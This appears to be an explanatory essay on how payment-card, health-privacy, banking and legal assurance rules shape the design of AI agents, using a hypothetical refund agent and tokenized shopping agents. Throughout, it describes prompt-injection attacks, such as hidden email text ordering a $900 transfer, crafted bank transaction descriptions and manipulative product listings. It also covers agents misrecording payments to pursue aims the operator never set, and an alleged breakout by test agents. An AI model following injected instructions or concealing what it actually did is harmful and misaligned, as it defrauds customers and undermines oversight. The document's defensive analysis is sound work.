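# How assurance rules in health care, payments, banking and law shape the design of AI agents

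## What assurance requirements are and how they reach an agent's design

An assurance requirement is a duty or expectation to show others, with evidence, that a system is under control. Such requirements come from laws, contracts, industry standards, supervisors' guidance and court doctrine, and firms in regulated industries often face several at once. A shop that takes card payments must meet the card industry's security standard, and a hospital must comply with federal health privacy law. Bank examiners read a bank's records about the models it uses, and a law firm may have to persuade a judge that its papers stayed confidential.

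These firms now also want AI agents, which can read records, send messages and move money with little supervision. Someone at the firm will have to account for what the agent did, and this affects which agent the firm buys or builds, including how much data it sees, which vendor runs the model, what the software records and where a person has to approve its actions. Some of these choices make agents safer, but others may only produce paperwork. Judging them requires a fairly concrete picture of what an agent does and how it goes wrong.

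### A refund agent and how it fails

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) notes that AI agents have no standard definition and defines them as language models that use tools. Here the term means a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds memory across turns and goal-directed plans, and the example below would probably meet that stricter definition too.

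A shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the email, uses a lookup tool to find the account and order, compares the order with the shop's refund policy, and calls a payment tool with an amount and a destination. After each call, the software adds the result to the model's input. That input therefore combines the shop's instructions, the customer's email and the account record, and the model uses all of it to choose the next step.

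An agent like this has legitimate access to every account, so it can disclose data, such as a customer's address, in an ordinary reply without anyone breaking in. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how a hostile instruction can change which tool a model selects and what it puts into the call. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) reproduces attack messages against customer service agents, including one that asks for a full patient record to be sent to "my lawyer", with the request split into fragments to disguise it.

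The agent can also take an action that nobody authorized, such as a refund above the limit or to the wrong person. Some attackers ask for this directly. In another message from the same collection, the sender tells the agent to forget the fare rules and give a full refund. Prompt injection is a less direct attack, in which someone places instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. The refund agent reads email from anyone, so an attacker could send one with a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to send $900 to a different account.

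Prompt injection is harder to fix than it looks. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Web developers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever is in the form as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and developers can only train or nudge it to give some of that text priority. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, after the "confused deputy" class of flaw, in which an outsider tricks a privileged program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

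Attackers are already trying prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, demanded around $88,000, and contained instructions that a person could not see but an email-reading agent could. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a weakness that the security firm Blue41 found at the digital bank Bunq. An attacker could send a victim two euro cents with a crafted description, and the bank's assistant would deliver a phishing message when the victim next asked about recent transactions. Blue41 sells protection against such attacks and is reporting its own test, but the mechanism is clear, since the model reads a description field that a stranger can write.

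*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested two models' responses to such text by giving them control of a cryptocurrency wallet in 20 short episodes, with injections planted in six of the ten tasks. Both models ignored a fake invoice, but both proposed a deposit to a fraudulent service planted in documentation, which a fixed allowlist blocked. Twenty episodes are very few for estimating how often a good model falls for injections, and the models had information showing they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

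The fake deposit does show that a bad payment can be stopped in two places. *APort Vault* (2026), which draws on 4,371 real attempts to get money out of a payment agent, describes both: the model can decline to request the transfer, or a check between the model and the tool can block it. A shop can show an auditor that check, but it can only test the model's judgement on a sample of cases.

An agent can produce wrong output without an attacker. The refund agent may misread the policy and refuse a customer who is owed money, or pay the same claim twice. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models passed all but one of the tasks and made no mistakes with payments or budgets. Dishonest sellers tricked nine of the 12 at least once, mostly with repeat charges or prices above the seller's own list. Dishonest sellers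 contribute to such errors, but a repeat charge can succeed without hidden instructions if the buyer does not check the bill.

Finally, an agent may pursue aims its operator did not set. Suppose the refund agent was rewarded in training for closing complaints, and it now pays off anyone who threatens to complain and records the payments as refunds for damaged goods. No outsider gave it that aim, and it isn't making a mistake at any step. In a possible real case, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the suit followed an alleged attack by 700 of OpenAI's test agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The allegation concerns what the agents did, so it doesn't establish what they were trying to achieve or whether their instructions led them to do it.

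If a fixed limit lets the payment tool send money only to the card that paid for the order, it blocks diverted payments whether the agent is following a hidden instruction in an email, making a mistake or pursuing a goal of its own. The agent can still email a customer's address to a stranger, or refund the right card when the shop doesn't owe a refund.

### Who checks, and what failure costs

A statute binds everyone it covers, and a public authority usually enforces it. The main example here is HIPAA, the US health privacy law, enforced by the health department's Office for Civil Rights. The office investigates, often after a complaint or a reported breach, and can impose fines and a supervised plan to fix the problems. A statute can also attach a duty to each decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down has to give reasons that "relate to and accurately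 describe the factors actually considered". Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) point out in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* that if an injected value silently alters an agent's credit decision, the lender's letter may state a false reason, and the lender may then have broken the law even if no further harm results.

A contractual standard applies through private agreement. Card networks bind merchants to PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, through the banks that process the merchants' payments. Assessors examine large merchants, while many smaller ones complete a self-assessment questionnaire. A merchant that doesn't comply may pay penalties or, at worst, lose the ability to take cards.

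Supervisory guidance is not binding, so a bank does not break the law merely by departing from it. US bank regulators publish guidance on sound model risk management, which covers how a bank tests, approves, monitors and documents its models, and examiners have it in mind when they visit. If they conclude that a practice is unsafe or unsound, the regulator can use its statutory powers to order changes. Guda and colleagues point out that the current version, of April 2026, excludes agents from its scope and leaves them to the bank's general risk management. A bank with an agent therefore has to work out for itself what an examiner will want to see.

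Legal privilege is a rule of evidence about which communications a court can force a party to hand over. A judge rules on a claim of privilege when an opponent in a lawsuit demands the documents, perhaps years after the law firm chose its software. No inspector checks that software in advance. If the firm loses the claim, the opponent gets to read the documents.

I would be wrong to treat these as equal pressures.

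A merchant facing a yearly assessment can plan around a known checklist, but a law firm has to guess what a future judge will find persuasive, so it will probably lean toward caution.

### Four routes from rule to design

A requirement's scope is the set of systems, people and vendors it applies to, and the easiest way to satisfy a requirement is often to keep the agent outside that scope. The shop can have its refund agent pass an order number to a payment system that looks up the card, so the agent never sees a card number. Guda and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, from agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Software extracted the few fields the check needed, so raw documents never reached the model. A proxy removed or replaced personal details, and the key linking the replacements to real people stayed inside the controlled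 environment. As a result, the rules on where personal data may go did not apply to the outside model provider. Attackers also had fewer places to hide instructions, although a crafted value in an extracted field could still get through. The design was less flexible, and cases that did not fit the fields went to people.

Firms pass requirements on to their suppliers through contracts. A hospital that wants a vendor to handle identifiable patient information needs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires for this, so it can't use a vendor that won't sign one, however good the vendor's model is. The contract may therefore settle who runs the model, and on what terms, before design begins. However, a signed contract is weak evidence of how an agent will behave. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," Mick McNeil, the head of the vendor Deliverance AI, told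 Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*. McNeil sells a platform, but David C, who does not, also warns buyers against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

A firm that expects to need evidence builds agents it can log and test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a structured record of every action, with its time, inputs and outputs, because an auditor can follow such a record without understanding the model's inner workings. It also recommends narrow agents, because the firm must answer for every tool it adds. Guda and colleagues found that ordinary logs were not enough, because several agents contributed to each decision in their system and an auditor wanted to know which document had supplied which reason. They attached a case number to every tool call, which meant reworking the interface of each tool.

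The firm also had to provide evidence about its agents' permissions. The agents had started out on broad service accounts, and access reviews found permissions that no role justified. Nobody had misused them, but the finding stood because the firm had to show that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate, and the absence of past misuse was not enough to prove that.

Responsibility means that a named person must make or approve the decision. The shop might hold every refund over $200 until a supervisor approves it. In the identity-checking system, roughly four cases in five went through the same day, and human reviewers finished the rest within a week. The older process had taken a median of two to three days for all cases, so some of the referred applicants may have waited longer than before. This is one deployment, described by people who built it, and it is better evidence of how rules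 enter a design than of how much they improve safety.

The routes can also conflict. A full log of the refund agent's work contains customers' emails and account details, so a firm that keeps the log as evidence for one requirement can create a new store of sensitive data that another requirement covers.

### Compliance theater

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a reviewer without reducing the risk the requirement is meant to address. The worry predates AI agents. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power followed the spread of auditing from finance into medicine, teaching and environmental policy, and traced it to political demands for accountability. He warned that organizations can learn to make themselves auditable, and that auditors can end up checking the system of paperwork around an activity more than the activity itself.

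Lauren Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, developed a related theory from American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, special offices and training. As these spread, lawyers and judges began to treat their mere presence as a sign of compliance, so the regulated firms came to define what the law meant. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, studied a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on such structures without scrutinizing them. This correlation does not rule out that some of those employers had better cases.

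Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors to report the same drift in privacy, where trainings, audits and paper trails stand in for protection. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) offers an economic reason to expect it with AI. Its model of vendors, customers and regulators predicts partial compliance when customers have weak audit rights and cannot easily switch vendors.

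Some of the structures did work, however. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which government agreements with goals and timetables for hiring raised the numbers of women and minority managers, while diversity training did little. The agreements made employers accountable for a result, whereas the training made them accountable for an activity. Power's position has also changed. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing does not inherently subvert an organization's values and may enhance them. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, discusses the criticism that the original book chose its cases by their outcome.

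Agents should be easier to assess than employers because their behavior can be tested directly. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues) found judges especially ready to defer where they had to infer an employer's intent, which nobody can observe directly. A shop can send its own refund agent an email containing malicious instructions and see what it does. Many teams apparently do not work this way. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes most AI compliance as risk registers, slide decks and hand-written reports with no connection to the code. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), which followed a team working on its duties under the EU's AI Act, had more mixed findings. The team already met some requirements through its normal practice, but compliance risked becoming symbolic where people saw no link between a requirement and the quality of the system.

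The identity-checking agents illustrate both possibilities. They logged their tool calls, which would have satisfied a reviewer who checked only that logs existed, but nobody could trace the entries to their cases. The agents also kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it, because they were using a superseded policy. A safeguard delayed the update by requiring a person to approve each new policy document before the agents could use it. Guda and colleagues credit internal audit, not attack testing, with finding both problems. Power's critics might defend this second layer of checking, which caught wrong output caused by a control that looked sound on paper.

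When judging a requirement, it helps to ask whether it addresses a real route to harm, whether it changes what the system can do, and whether anyone would notice if the control it calls for stopped working.

For the refund agent, a rule that money can go only to the original card does well on the first two. It may do badly on the last, because a careless software update could remove the limit while honest refunds still went through, so someone has to test it occasionally by trying a forbidden payment. A written policy that the agent must ignore instructions in emails addresses a real danger but changes nothing by itself. The supervisor who approves refunds over $200 is a real barrier when few requests are waiting, but with 300 waiting, the supervisor may stop reading them, and the process will look the same from the outside.

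A log does not restrict the agent, so it fails the test of what the system can do. But without one, the shop has little chance of noticing that its other controls have failed. A log's value depends on someone using it, for instance by picking ten refunds a month and trying to reconstruct each from the record.

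## Payment cards: keeping the card number away from the agent

The refund agent passes an order number to a payment system and never receives the card number. This design is cheaper for the shop because the card industry's security rules apply in full to shops that store card numbers, but much less to shops that never handle them. Companies that build agents to buy things on a person's behalf have a similar reason to keep card numbers away from the model.

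Visa, Mastercard and other card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write the standard, PCI DSS. The Council leaves enforcement to the brands and the merchants' banks, which also decide what proof a merchant has to give, as Malone explains in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025).

### What brings an agent into scope

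The PCI Security Standards Council's current *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers the card number, the name and expiry date that appear with it, and secrets such as the PIN and the card's security code. A merchant may store the card number if it makes the number unreadable, for instance by encrypting it. It may not keep the security code after the bank has authorized the payment, even if the code is encrypted.

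A system is in scope if it stores, processes or transmits card data, if it has an unrestricted connection to a system that does, or if it could affect the data's security in some other way. The last condition excludes only systems isolated well enough that an attacker who took one over still could not affect the security of card data. This is a sensible test for an AI agent because the assessor doesn't have to predict whether the model will resist prompt injection. The assessor can assume it won't and check what the agent could then reach.

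Suppose a shop runs three agents. The first handles refunds and receives only a confirmation from the payment system, so it is probably out of scope if the shop has properly separated it from that system. The second helps staff with billing disputes and can open full payment records, so it is in scope, along with any log that stores what it reads. The third writes code for the shop's website. It never sees a card number, but it is also in scope because it could change the page that links to the payment form so that customers go to a thief's form instead.

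PCI DSS doesn't require a shop to isolate its payment systems from the rest of its network, but without isolation the whole network is in scope for the assessment. The Council recommends isolation because it can lower the cost of the assessment and because card data is safer in a few well-controlled places.

Even if a shop designs its agent to avoid card numbers, a customer may paste one into a complaint email. The number would then be in the agent's input, in the log and on the servers of whoever runs the model. To prevent this, the shop would need a filter that removes card numbers before the text reaches the model. Software can find most of them because they have standard lengths and a check digit, but a simple filter would miss a photo of the card.

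Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, argues in *PCI DSS and the AI Agent Era* that a merchant should treat the company running the model as a third-party service provider, because it receives every prompt. For the most sensitive work, Revilla suggests running a model in-house. Keeping card numbers out of the prompts is cheaper where the task allows it.

### 27 requirements or about 252

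The length of the self-assessment questionnaire depends on how much of the card handling a merchant does. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire Instructions and Guidelines* (2025) gives the number of requirements for most kinds of online shop.

| How the online shop takes cards | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A payment company hosts the webpage and the shop has no access to it | 14 |
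| The shop's page redirects to the payment company's page or embeds its form | 27 |
| The shop's site creates the payment form or loads scripts for it, but card data goes straight to the payment company | 139 |
| The shop stores card numbers electronically | About 252 |

The PCI Security Standards Council describes the last case only as "all" requirements. The 252 comes from Dionach, a security firm, which counted the requirements in version 4.0. The Council reports that version 4.0.1 added and deleted none. I'd treat the figure as approximate, because Dionach counted 151 for the third row, against the Council's 139 now, and some of the 252 won't apply to every shop. One requirement can also contain several tasks, so a shop with nine times as many requirements doesn't necessarily have nine times as much work.

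Still, the difference is large enough to affect design. Suppose the shop wants an agent to take orders by chat. If customers type their card numbers into the chat, the shop is processing card data and is likely to face the full list. If the agent instead sends a link to the payment company's page, the shop may be able to stay at 27, and the agent has no card numbers to leak, though having to leave the chat to pay will probably lose the shop a few sales.

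A company that sells agents to merchants has even more reason to avoid card numbers. The short questionnaires are for merchants only, and a service provider that is allowed to assess itself must use the longest one, which has 278 requirements by Dionach's count. Very Good Security tells agent builders that "the simplest solution is scope management". It sells tools for keeping card data out of other companies' systems, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the advice is consistent with the requirement counts.

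Malone describes how the Council took two requirements for protecting payment pages off the short list in January 2025, after merchants complained that they were complex to implement. The merchant now has to confirm that its site is not susceptible to attacks from scripts. The underlying requirements remain in PCI DSS, but a small shop can give this confirmation in March and then let a coding agent change the site every day. The reliability of the confirmation then depends on how well the shop controls those changes.

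Large merchants have also used the short lists in their full assessments. According to GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria*, many of them and their assessors cited a Council FAQ to justify applying fewer requirements. The Council revised that FAQ on August 31, 2026, so a merchant that relied on the old wording can't assume its reduced assessment is still valid.

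### How a payment token works

A shopping agent needs something a store will accept as payment, so an order number is not enough. Payment tokenization gives the agent a substitute for the card number, called a token (unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process). Some payment tokens are only references in one payment company's database. The card networks' tokens travel through the ordinary payment system, and the network can attach conditions to them.

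Take a shopper who wants an agent to buy a kettle today from one store, for at most $200. The details vary between schemes, but the process is roughly this:

1. The shopper enrolls a card with the network or a digital wallet, outside the conversation with the agent. The bank that issued the card checks that the shopper is the cardholder, perhaps with a code sent to a phone.
2. The network creates a token and stores its link to the real card number in a secure vault. It also records the limits, which here are the store, the $200 and the end of the day, and may tie the token to this particular agent.
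3. The agent receives the token or permission to use it. The company running the model never needs the card number.
4. At checkout, the agent submits the token, usually with a one-time code for that purchase. The store sends both to its bank, which passes them to the network.
5. The network checks the code and the limits. If the purchase is at another store or costs $250, it declines. Otherwise it looks up the real card number and asks the issuing bank to authorize the payment.
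6. The bank checks the account for available credit and signs of fraud, then approves or declines. The answer goes back to the store with the token, so the store doesn't see the card number either.

If a thief copies the token, the network can cancel it and the shopper keeps the same card.

usd, a security firm, explains that tokens often do not count as card data under PCI DSS, so using them reduces the effort and cost of an audit. That gives merchants and agent companies a reason to adopt tokens. It gives them no reason to limit those tokens, because a token that works at any store for any amount would still keep the card number out of the agent. The Council recommends limits on spending, merchants and lifetime, but describes them as beyond the scope of PCI requirements. So the standard's main contribution is to protect the number. The limits on what an agent can spend come from the card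 networks, banks and cardholders, who have their own reasons to want them.

### The Council's principles for AI

In September 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council published principles for AI in payment systems, divided into what AI systems must, should not, should and may be. The only "must" is that a firm using AI still has to meet every applicable PCI requirement. If an agent handles card numbers, the firm has to protect them in storage and in transit as it would in any other system, however hard the model is to understand. The other principles are guidance, although some refer to requirements that already bind the firm.

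The Council advises firms not to give AI systems high-impact secrets, such as encryption keys, or unprotected card data, because models can reveal data they have been exposed to, sometimes without a malicious prompt. An AI system should have access only to the data and systems its job requires. It shouldn't generate passwords or keys, because the Council considers models as bad as people at producing random values. It also shouldn't hold a role that involves formally accepting responsibility, such as giving management approval. In software development, AI may write, test and deploy code, but a person should be involved in the process. For the shop's coding agent, this would mean that somebody looks at a change before it reaches the page that leads to the payment form.

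The Council recommends that firms give each AI system its own narrow credentials, which the firm can track and revoke. It says firms should log what the system does, including the prompts and the reasoning behind an output where possible, and make one person responsible for its actions. They should also test the system before and during use, isolate it, guard against malicious input and malformed output, and have a simple way to switch it off. The Council also suggests treating the AI as a potential "malicious insider" when planning for incidents.

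The list of permitted uses is fairly broad. AI may handle protected payment data, such as payment tokens or single-use card numbers, and may inform an approval decision or carry it out. It may talk to customers, draft policies and write software. It may act without prior approval to contain an attack, for example by isolating a machine. It may also summarize security logs, but the Council warns that a system may keep reporting that all is well when it isn't.

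Of these measures, giving the refund agent its own credentials would help most. If something goes wrong, the shop can cut the agent off without locking out the staff, and an attacker gains only the access the agent had. Both protections hold even if the model has been completely fooled. Guarding against malicious input is worth attempting, but it depends on recognizing the attack, which is unreliable for the reasons given earlier. Logs of reasoning fall between the two in usefulness. They can help an investigator, but a model's written reasoning is not always an accurate account of why it acted. A log of full prompts will also contain any card number a customer pasted in, so the filter has to run before prompts reach the log as well as before they reach the model.

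Revilla complains that PCI DSS does not cover agents because it was designed for human users and conventional service accounts. Revilla's post mentions the Council's March 2025 guidance on how assessors should use AI but not the later principles, which address part of this complaint. Its advice is more concrete than the Council's. In the setup Revilla has found both most dangerous and most common, an agent runs on an employee's own computer and can use that person's keys, existing network connections and logged-in accounts. Revilla recommends giving the agent a separate machine and accounts, and having a person confirm every change to live data.

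Revilla also claims that an agent that can only read cannot leak data, even after a successful injection. This seems too strong. If the agent can reply to an email or open a web address, it can send out what it has read without changing any record.

PCI DSS, the binding standard, may eventually cover agents more directly. The PCI Security Standards Council began work on the next version with a consultation from June 3 to July 20, 2026, and invited comments on how the standard could support AI. For now, the principles are the closest thing merchants have to an official interpretation of how the standard applies to agents.

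### Payment schemes built for agents

The card networks have moved faster than the standard. Mastercard announced its scheme, Agent Pay, in April 2025. According to Eco, a payments vendor, its tokens tie a card to a specific agent, a set of merchants and the terms the cardholder agreed to. Eco also reports that the scheme became available to all US Mastercard cardholders in November 2025, though this doesn't show that many people use it.

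Mastercard launched another option in September 2026, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). A cardholder gives an agent a virtual card and can cap its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. Visa was still rolling out its equivalent, Visa Intelligent Commerce, at the time. Both networks seem to want more than transaction fees, and *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes them as competing to control the rules for authenticating agents and authorizing their purchases.

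A token lets the network check a payment against limits, but a store or bank may also want evidence of what the buyer asked for. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records who authorized the agent and what it was allowed to buy. Mastercard also offers merchants data on the contents of the cart, the transaction limits and when the permission is valid. Merchants could use this data in a dispute.

OpenAI and Stripe released their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025 to let people buy from stores through ChatGPT. The buyer confirms the purchase in the chat, and Stripe issues a token for one seller with a maximum amount and an expiry time. The seller charges the token through its own payment provider and remains responsible for the order. The protocol relies on the buyer's confirmation and the token's limits, whereas Google's scheme uses a chain of documents signed for the buyer. It is unclear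 how much shopping goes through the protocol in late 2026.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the most elaborate proof of the buyer's intent. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes how it works. When the buyer is present, the agent fills a cart and the store signs a description of the final order. AP2 then uses two documents to show that the buyer agreed to the order, a checkout mandate for the store and a payment mandate for the companies handling the money. Both contain a fingerprint computed from the signed order, so any change to the order would produce a different one.

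Before anyone signs the mandates, a "trusted surface" (a screen or device that no language model controls) shows them to the buyer and asks for approval, so the agent can't approve its own purchase. Once the mandates are signed, a credential provider, such as a wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a token. The store compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed earlier. If someone has swapped the kettle for a television, the fingerprints don't match and the sale fails.

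Version 0.2, from April 2026, also lets an agent buy while the buyer is away. The buyer first approves open mandates, which contain limits but no finished order and name the agent by its public key. When the agent finds a suitable kettle, it signs the final mandates with its matching private key. The store and the credential provider must then check that the named agent signed them and that the purchase is within the limits. Another agent that copied the open mandates could not use them without the private key.

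This design is careful, but few people have been able to rely on it. In a study published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment, so they had to build their own.

Shoppers don't seem eager for these schemes. Sataua cites a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide, in which 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them. ACI sells to merchants preparing for this market, so it has no obvious reason to want a low figure. However, what people say about buying clothes may not predict whether they will let an AI buy their groceries or printer ink.

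### A card number against a $200 token

To see how much the token protects the shopper, suppose the shopper's card has $8,000 of unused credit. The shopping agent opens a product page with hidden instructions that give an attacker control of everything the agent can read and do.

If the agent holds the full card number, expiry date and security code, an attacker can copy them and spend at any online store that accepts them. The largest possible loss on the existing credit is $8,000. The bank's fraud checks will often stop the spending sooner, but the agent's design doesn't guarantee that. Switching off the agent doesn't help, because the attacker can still use or sell the number until the bank blocks the card.

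Now suppose that the agent holds only a token with a total limit of $200, valid at one store for one day. The largest possible loss is $200, a fortieth as much. If the network has also tied the token to the agent, the attacker can't use a copy and has to make the purchase through the hijacked agent.

"Loss" here means the total, whoever pays it. US law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, so a bank or merchant would normally absorb most of the $8,000. This gives the networks and banks one reason to want limits that PCI DSS doesn't require.

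The difference is even larger for the company that runs the agent. If it stores card numbers for 10,000 such shoppers, a thief who breaks in could in theory reach $80 million of credit. If it uses tokens and 500 shoppers have one active on the day of the break-in, at most $100,000 is at stake, spread over the stores where those tokens work.

This depends on how the limit is defined. If the $200 applies to each purchase and the token can be reused, 40 purchases in a day would bring the loss back to $8,000. If the agent can request a new $200 token every day without asking anyone, a patient attacker could spend $6,000 in a month. The safe version limits total spending, and the agent can't renew or raise that limit by itself. An auditor who checks only that the firm uses tokens would miss an unsafe limit.

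### Purchases that pass every check

The token works only at the kettle store, but it doesn't stop the attacker from spending the $200 there. Unless a separate check covers the delivery address, the attacker may be able to have a $200 coffee machine sent somewhere else.

A dishonest seller can exploit the agent more easily. Its listing might contain hidden text that persuades the agent to choose a $199 kettle over a better one for $40. The network approves the payment because the store is permitted, the amount is within the limit and the token is still valid. The risk is greater on a marketplace, where a single permitted "merchant" may cover thousands of sellers. And if the agent chooses the store before anyone sets the limits, it may obtain a token that works only at the attacker's shop.

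The token also doesn't protect the other information the agent holds, so a hijacked shopping agent can still disclose a home address or a list of past purchases. Repeat charges, which several models fell for in the tests with dishonest sellers described earlier, are easier to deal with, since a single-use token will block them and a limit on the total will contain them.

Signed mandates leave much the same gap. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2's process for buyers who are present. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary, malicious content could change how the agent ranked products and make it leak user data, despite the signed mandates. The signatures protect the order only after the agent has put it together, so they don't protect the reasoning that led to it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes further attacks that leave the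 signatures valid, and proposes a defense.

Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 more systematically. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one system configuration, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted. Because they attacked systems they had built themselves, the results show that these attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a commercial service with its own fraud checks. They also demonstrated countermeasures for the eight threats and built a scanner that tests an AP2 system for the threats that apply to it.

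A new version can fix some of the flaws. Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse a mandate in the first version of AP2 or attach it to a different transaction, and version 0.2 added defenses against replay. Misleading listings are a harder problem because AP2's designers could keep the language model away from the approval screen, but the agent still has to read listings to shop. The designers evidently expected this kind of trouble, since the specification treats every role played by a language model as a potential attacker.

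The buyer can narrow the permission to something like "this model of kettle, up to $60, delivered to my home," which leaves an attacker few ways to misuse it. But a shopper who already knows the model and price could easily buy the kettle without an agent. The agent is more useful when the request is vague, and a vague request is harder to turn into limits that a store or network can check. For larger sums, the buyer could instead approve the final order, as in AP2 when the buyer is present. The buyer would then notice if the agent had chosen a television instead of a kettle, but might not notice that it had passed over a cheaper kettle.

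It isn't clear who pays when such a purchase goes wrong. Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases carry the same protections as other card payments. Asked who would be responsible for a wrong or unauthorized agent purchase, the company pointed to the Verifiable Intent record and did not name anyone. That record should help a shopper whose agent went outside its instructions. It could hurt the shopper who bought the $199 kettle, because it would show that the shopper had allowed the agent to spend up to $200 at that store.

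## Patient records: contracts, de-identification and hospital agents

The refund agent can do its job without seeing a card number, but a hospital agent usually has to read the diagnoses and drug doses that make a record private. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital give an agent full patient records, even if the model runs on another company's computers, as long as the hospital signs the right contract and protects the data. Instead, or as well, the hospital can remove the details that identify patients, after which HIPAA's privacy rules no longer apply.

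### Whom the law covers

HIPAA binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the clearinghouses that process their billing data. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) explains that the law also binds their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information on their behalf. A company that runs a model for a hospital becomes a business associate as soon as the hospital's patient information reaches its servers.

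The law protects information that identifies a person and concerns their health, their care or the payment for it. This includes a blood test result with a name on it and a cancer clinic's appointment list, even though the list contains no diagnoses.

If a nurse pastes a patient's chart into a chatbot that the hospital has no contract for, the law presumes a breach, whatever the nurse intended. The hospital has to tell the patient within 60 days unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Fines can reach $50,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, with yearly caps of up to about $2 million.

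### The contract and the cloud

A hospital needs a business associate agreement before a vendor receives identifiable records. The agreement sets out what the vendor may do with the data and requires it to protect them. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) recommends that the agreement cover hosting, training, logging and evaluation, because a contract written for file storage may omit the last three. According to Morgan Lewis, a law firm, a hospital can't rely on identifiable records to train a general-purpose model, even if it first used them for treatment.

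HIPAA doesn't require a hospital to run the model itself. According to the law firm Hunton, 2016 guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) allows cloud services to store and process patient information under a business associate agreement. So a hospital that runs the model in-house does so for other reasons. Encrypting the records doesn't remove the need for the agreement. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that a cloud company storing encrypted records without the key still counts as a business associate.

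The contract applies to a particular product, so the model's name is a poor guide to whether a hospital can use the product. Holland & Hart reports that only some of the AI tools OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sell to businesses come with a business associate agreement. The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot typically have none. Covered and consumer versions look alike, but a doctor who types a patient's details into the consumer version on a personal phone is probably committing a violation.

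Agents make this harder to manage because they use tools. Suppose a hospital's agent runs on a covered model but also has an ordinary web search tool. If it searches for a patient's name and symptoms, it sends patient information to a search company that hasn't signed a contract. The hospital can prevent this without relying on the model's judgement, either by removing the search tool or by filtering what the agent sends to it.

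For some records, a contract with the vendor isn't enough. Sharing psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps apart from the main record generally requires the patient's specific authorization, even when the vendor is a business associate. Records from addiction treatment programs fall under a separate, stricter federal rule. An agent with access to "the whole record" may have access to too much, and the simplest fix is to store these records where its tools can't reach them.

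### Reading no more than necessary

HIPAA also has a minimum necessary standard. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* says that hospitals and insurers must take reasonable steps to limit the use and disclosure of patient information to what the purpose requires. The standard constrains agents less when the purpose is treatment. One doctor can send another a patient's full record for treatment. Use of the record inside a hospital isn't exempt, but HHS's FAQ *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of...* says the hospital may set access by role, and a role may include access to entire medical records.

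The rules are stricter for administrative work. Holland & Hart thinks pasting a whole record into a chatbot to draft a single letter probably discloses too much.

Role-based access works well enough for people because they have limited time and some fear of being caught. A doctor with access to 10,000 records will open a few dozen a day. An agent with the same role could open all of them overnight, because the role doesn't limit how many records its holder can open.

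In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) tested whether agents retrieve identifying details they don't need. They gave five models 100 synthetic patient records, a tool that returned patients' identifiers, and a set of clinical tasks, only some of which needed the identifiers. Each record contained a "canary", an invented identifier that software could look for in the final answer. The researchers ran 374,000 trials, varying the strictness of the privacy policy in the model's instructions and the wording of the user's request.

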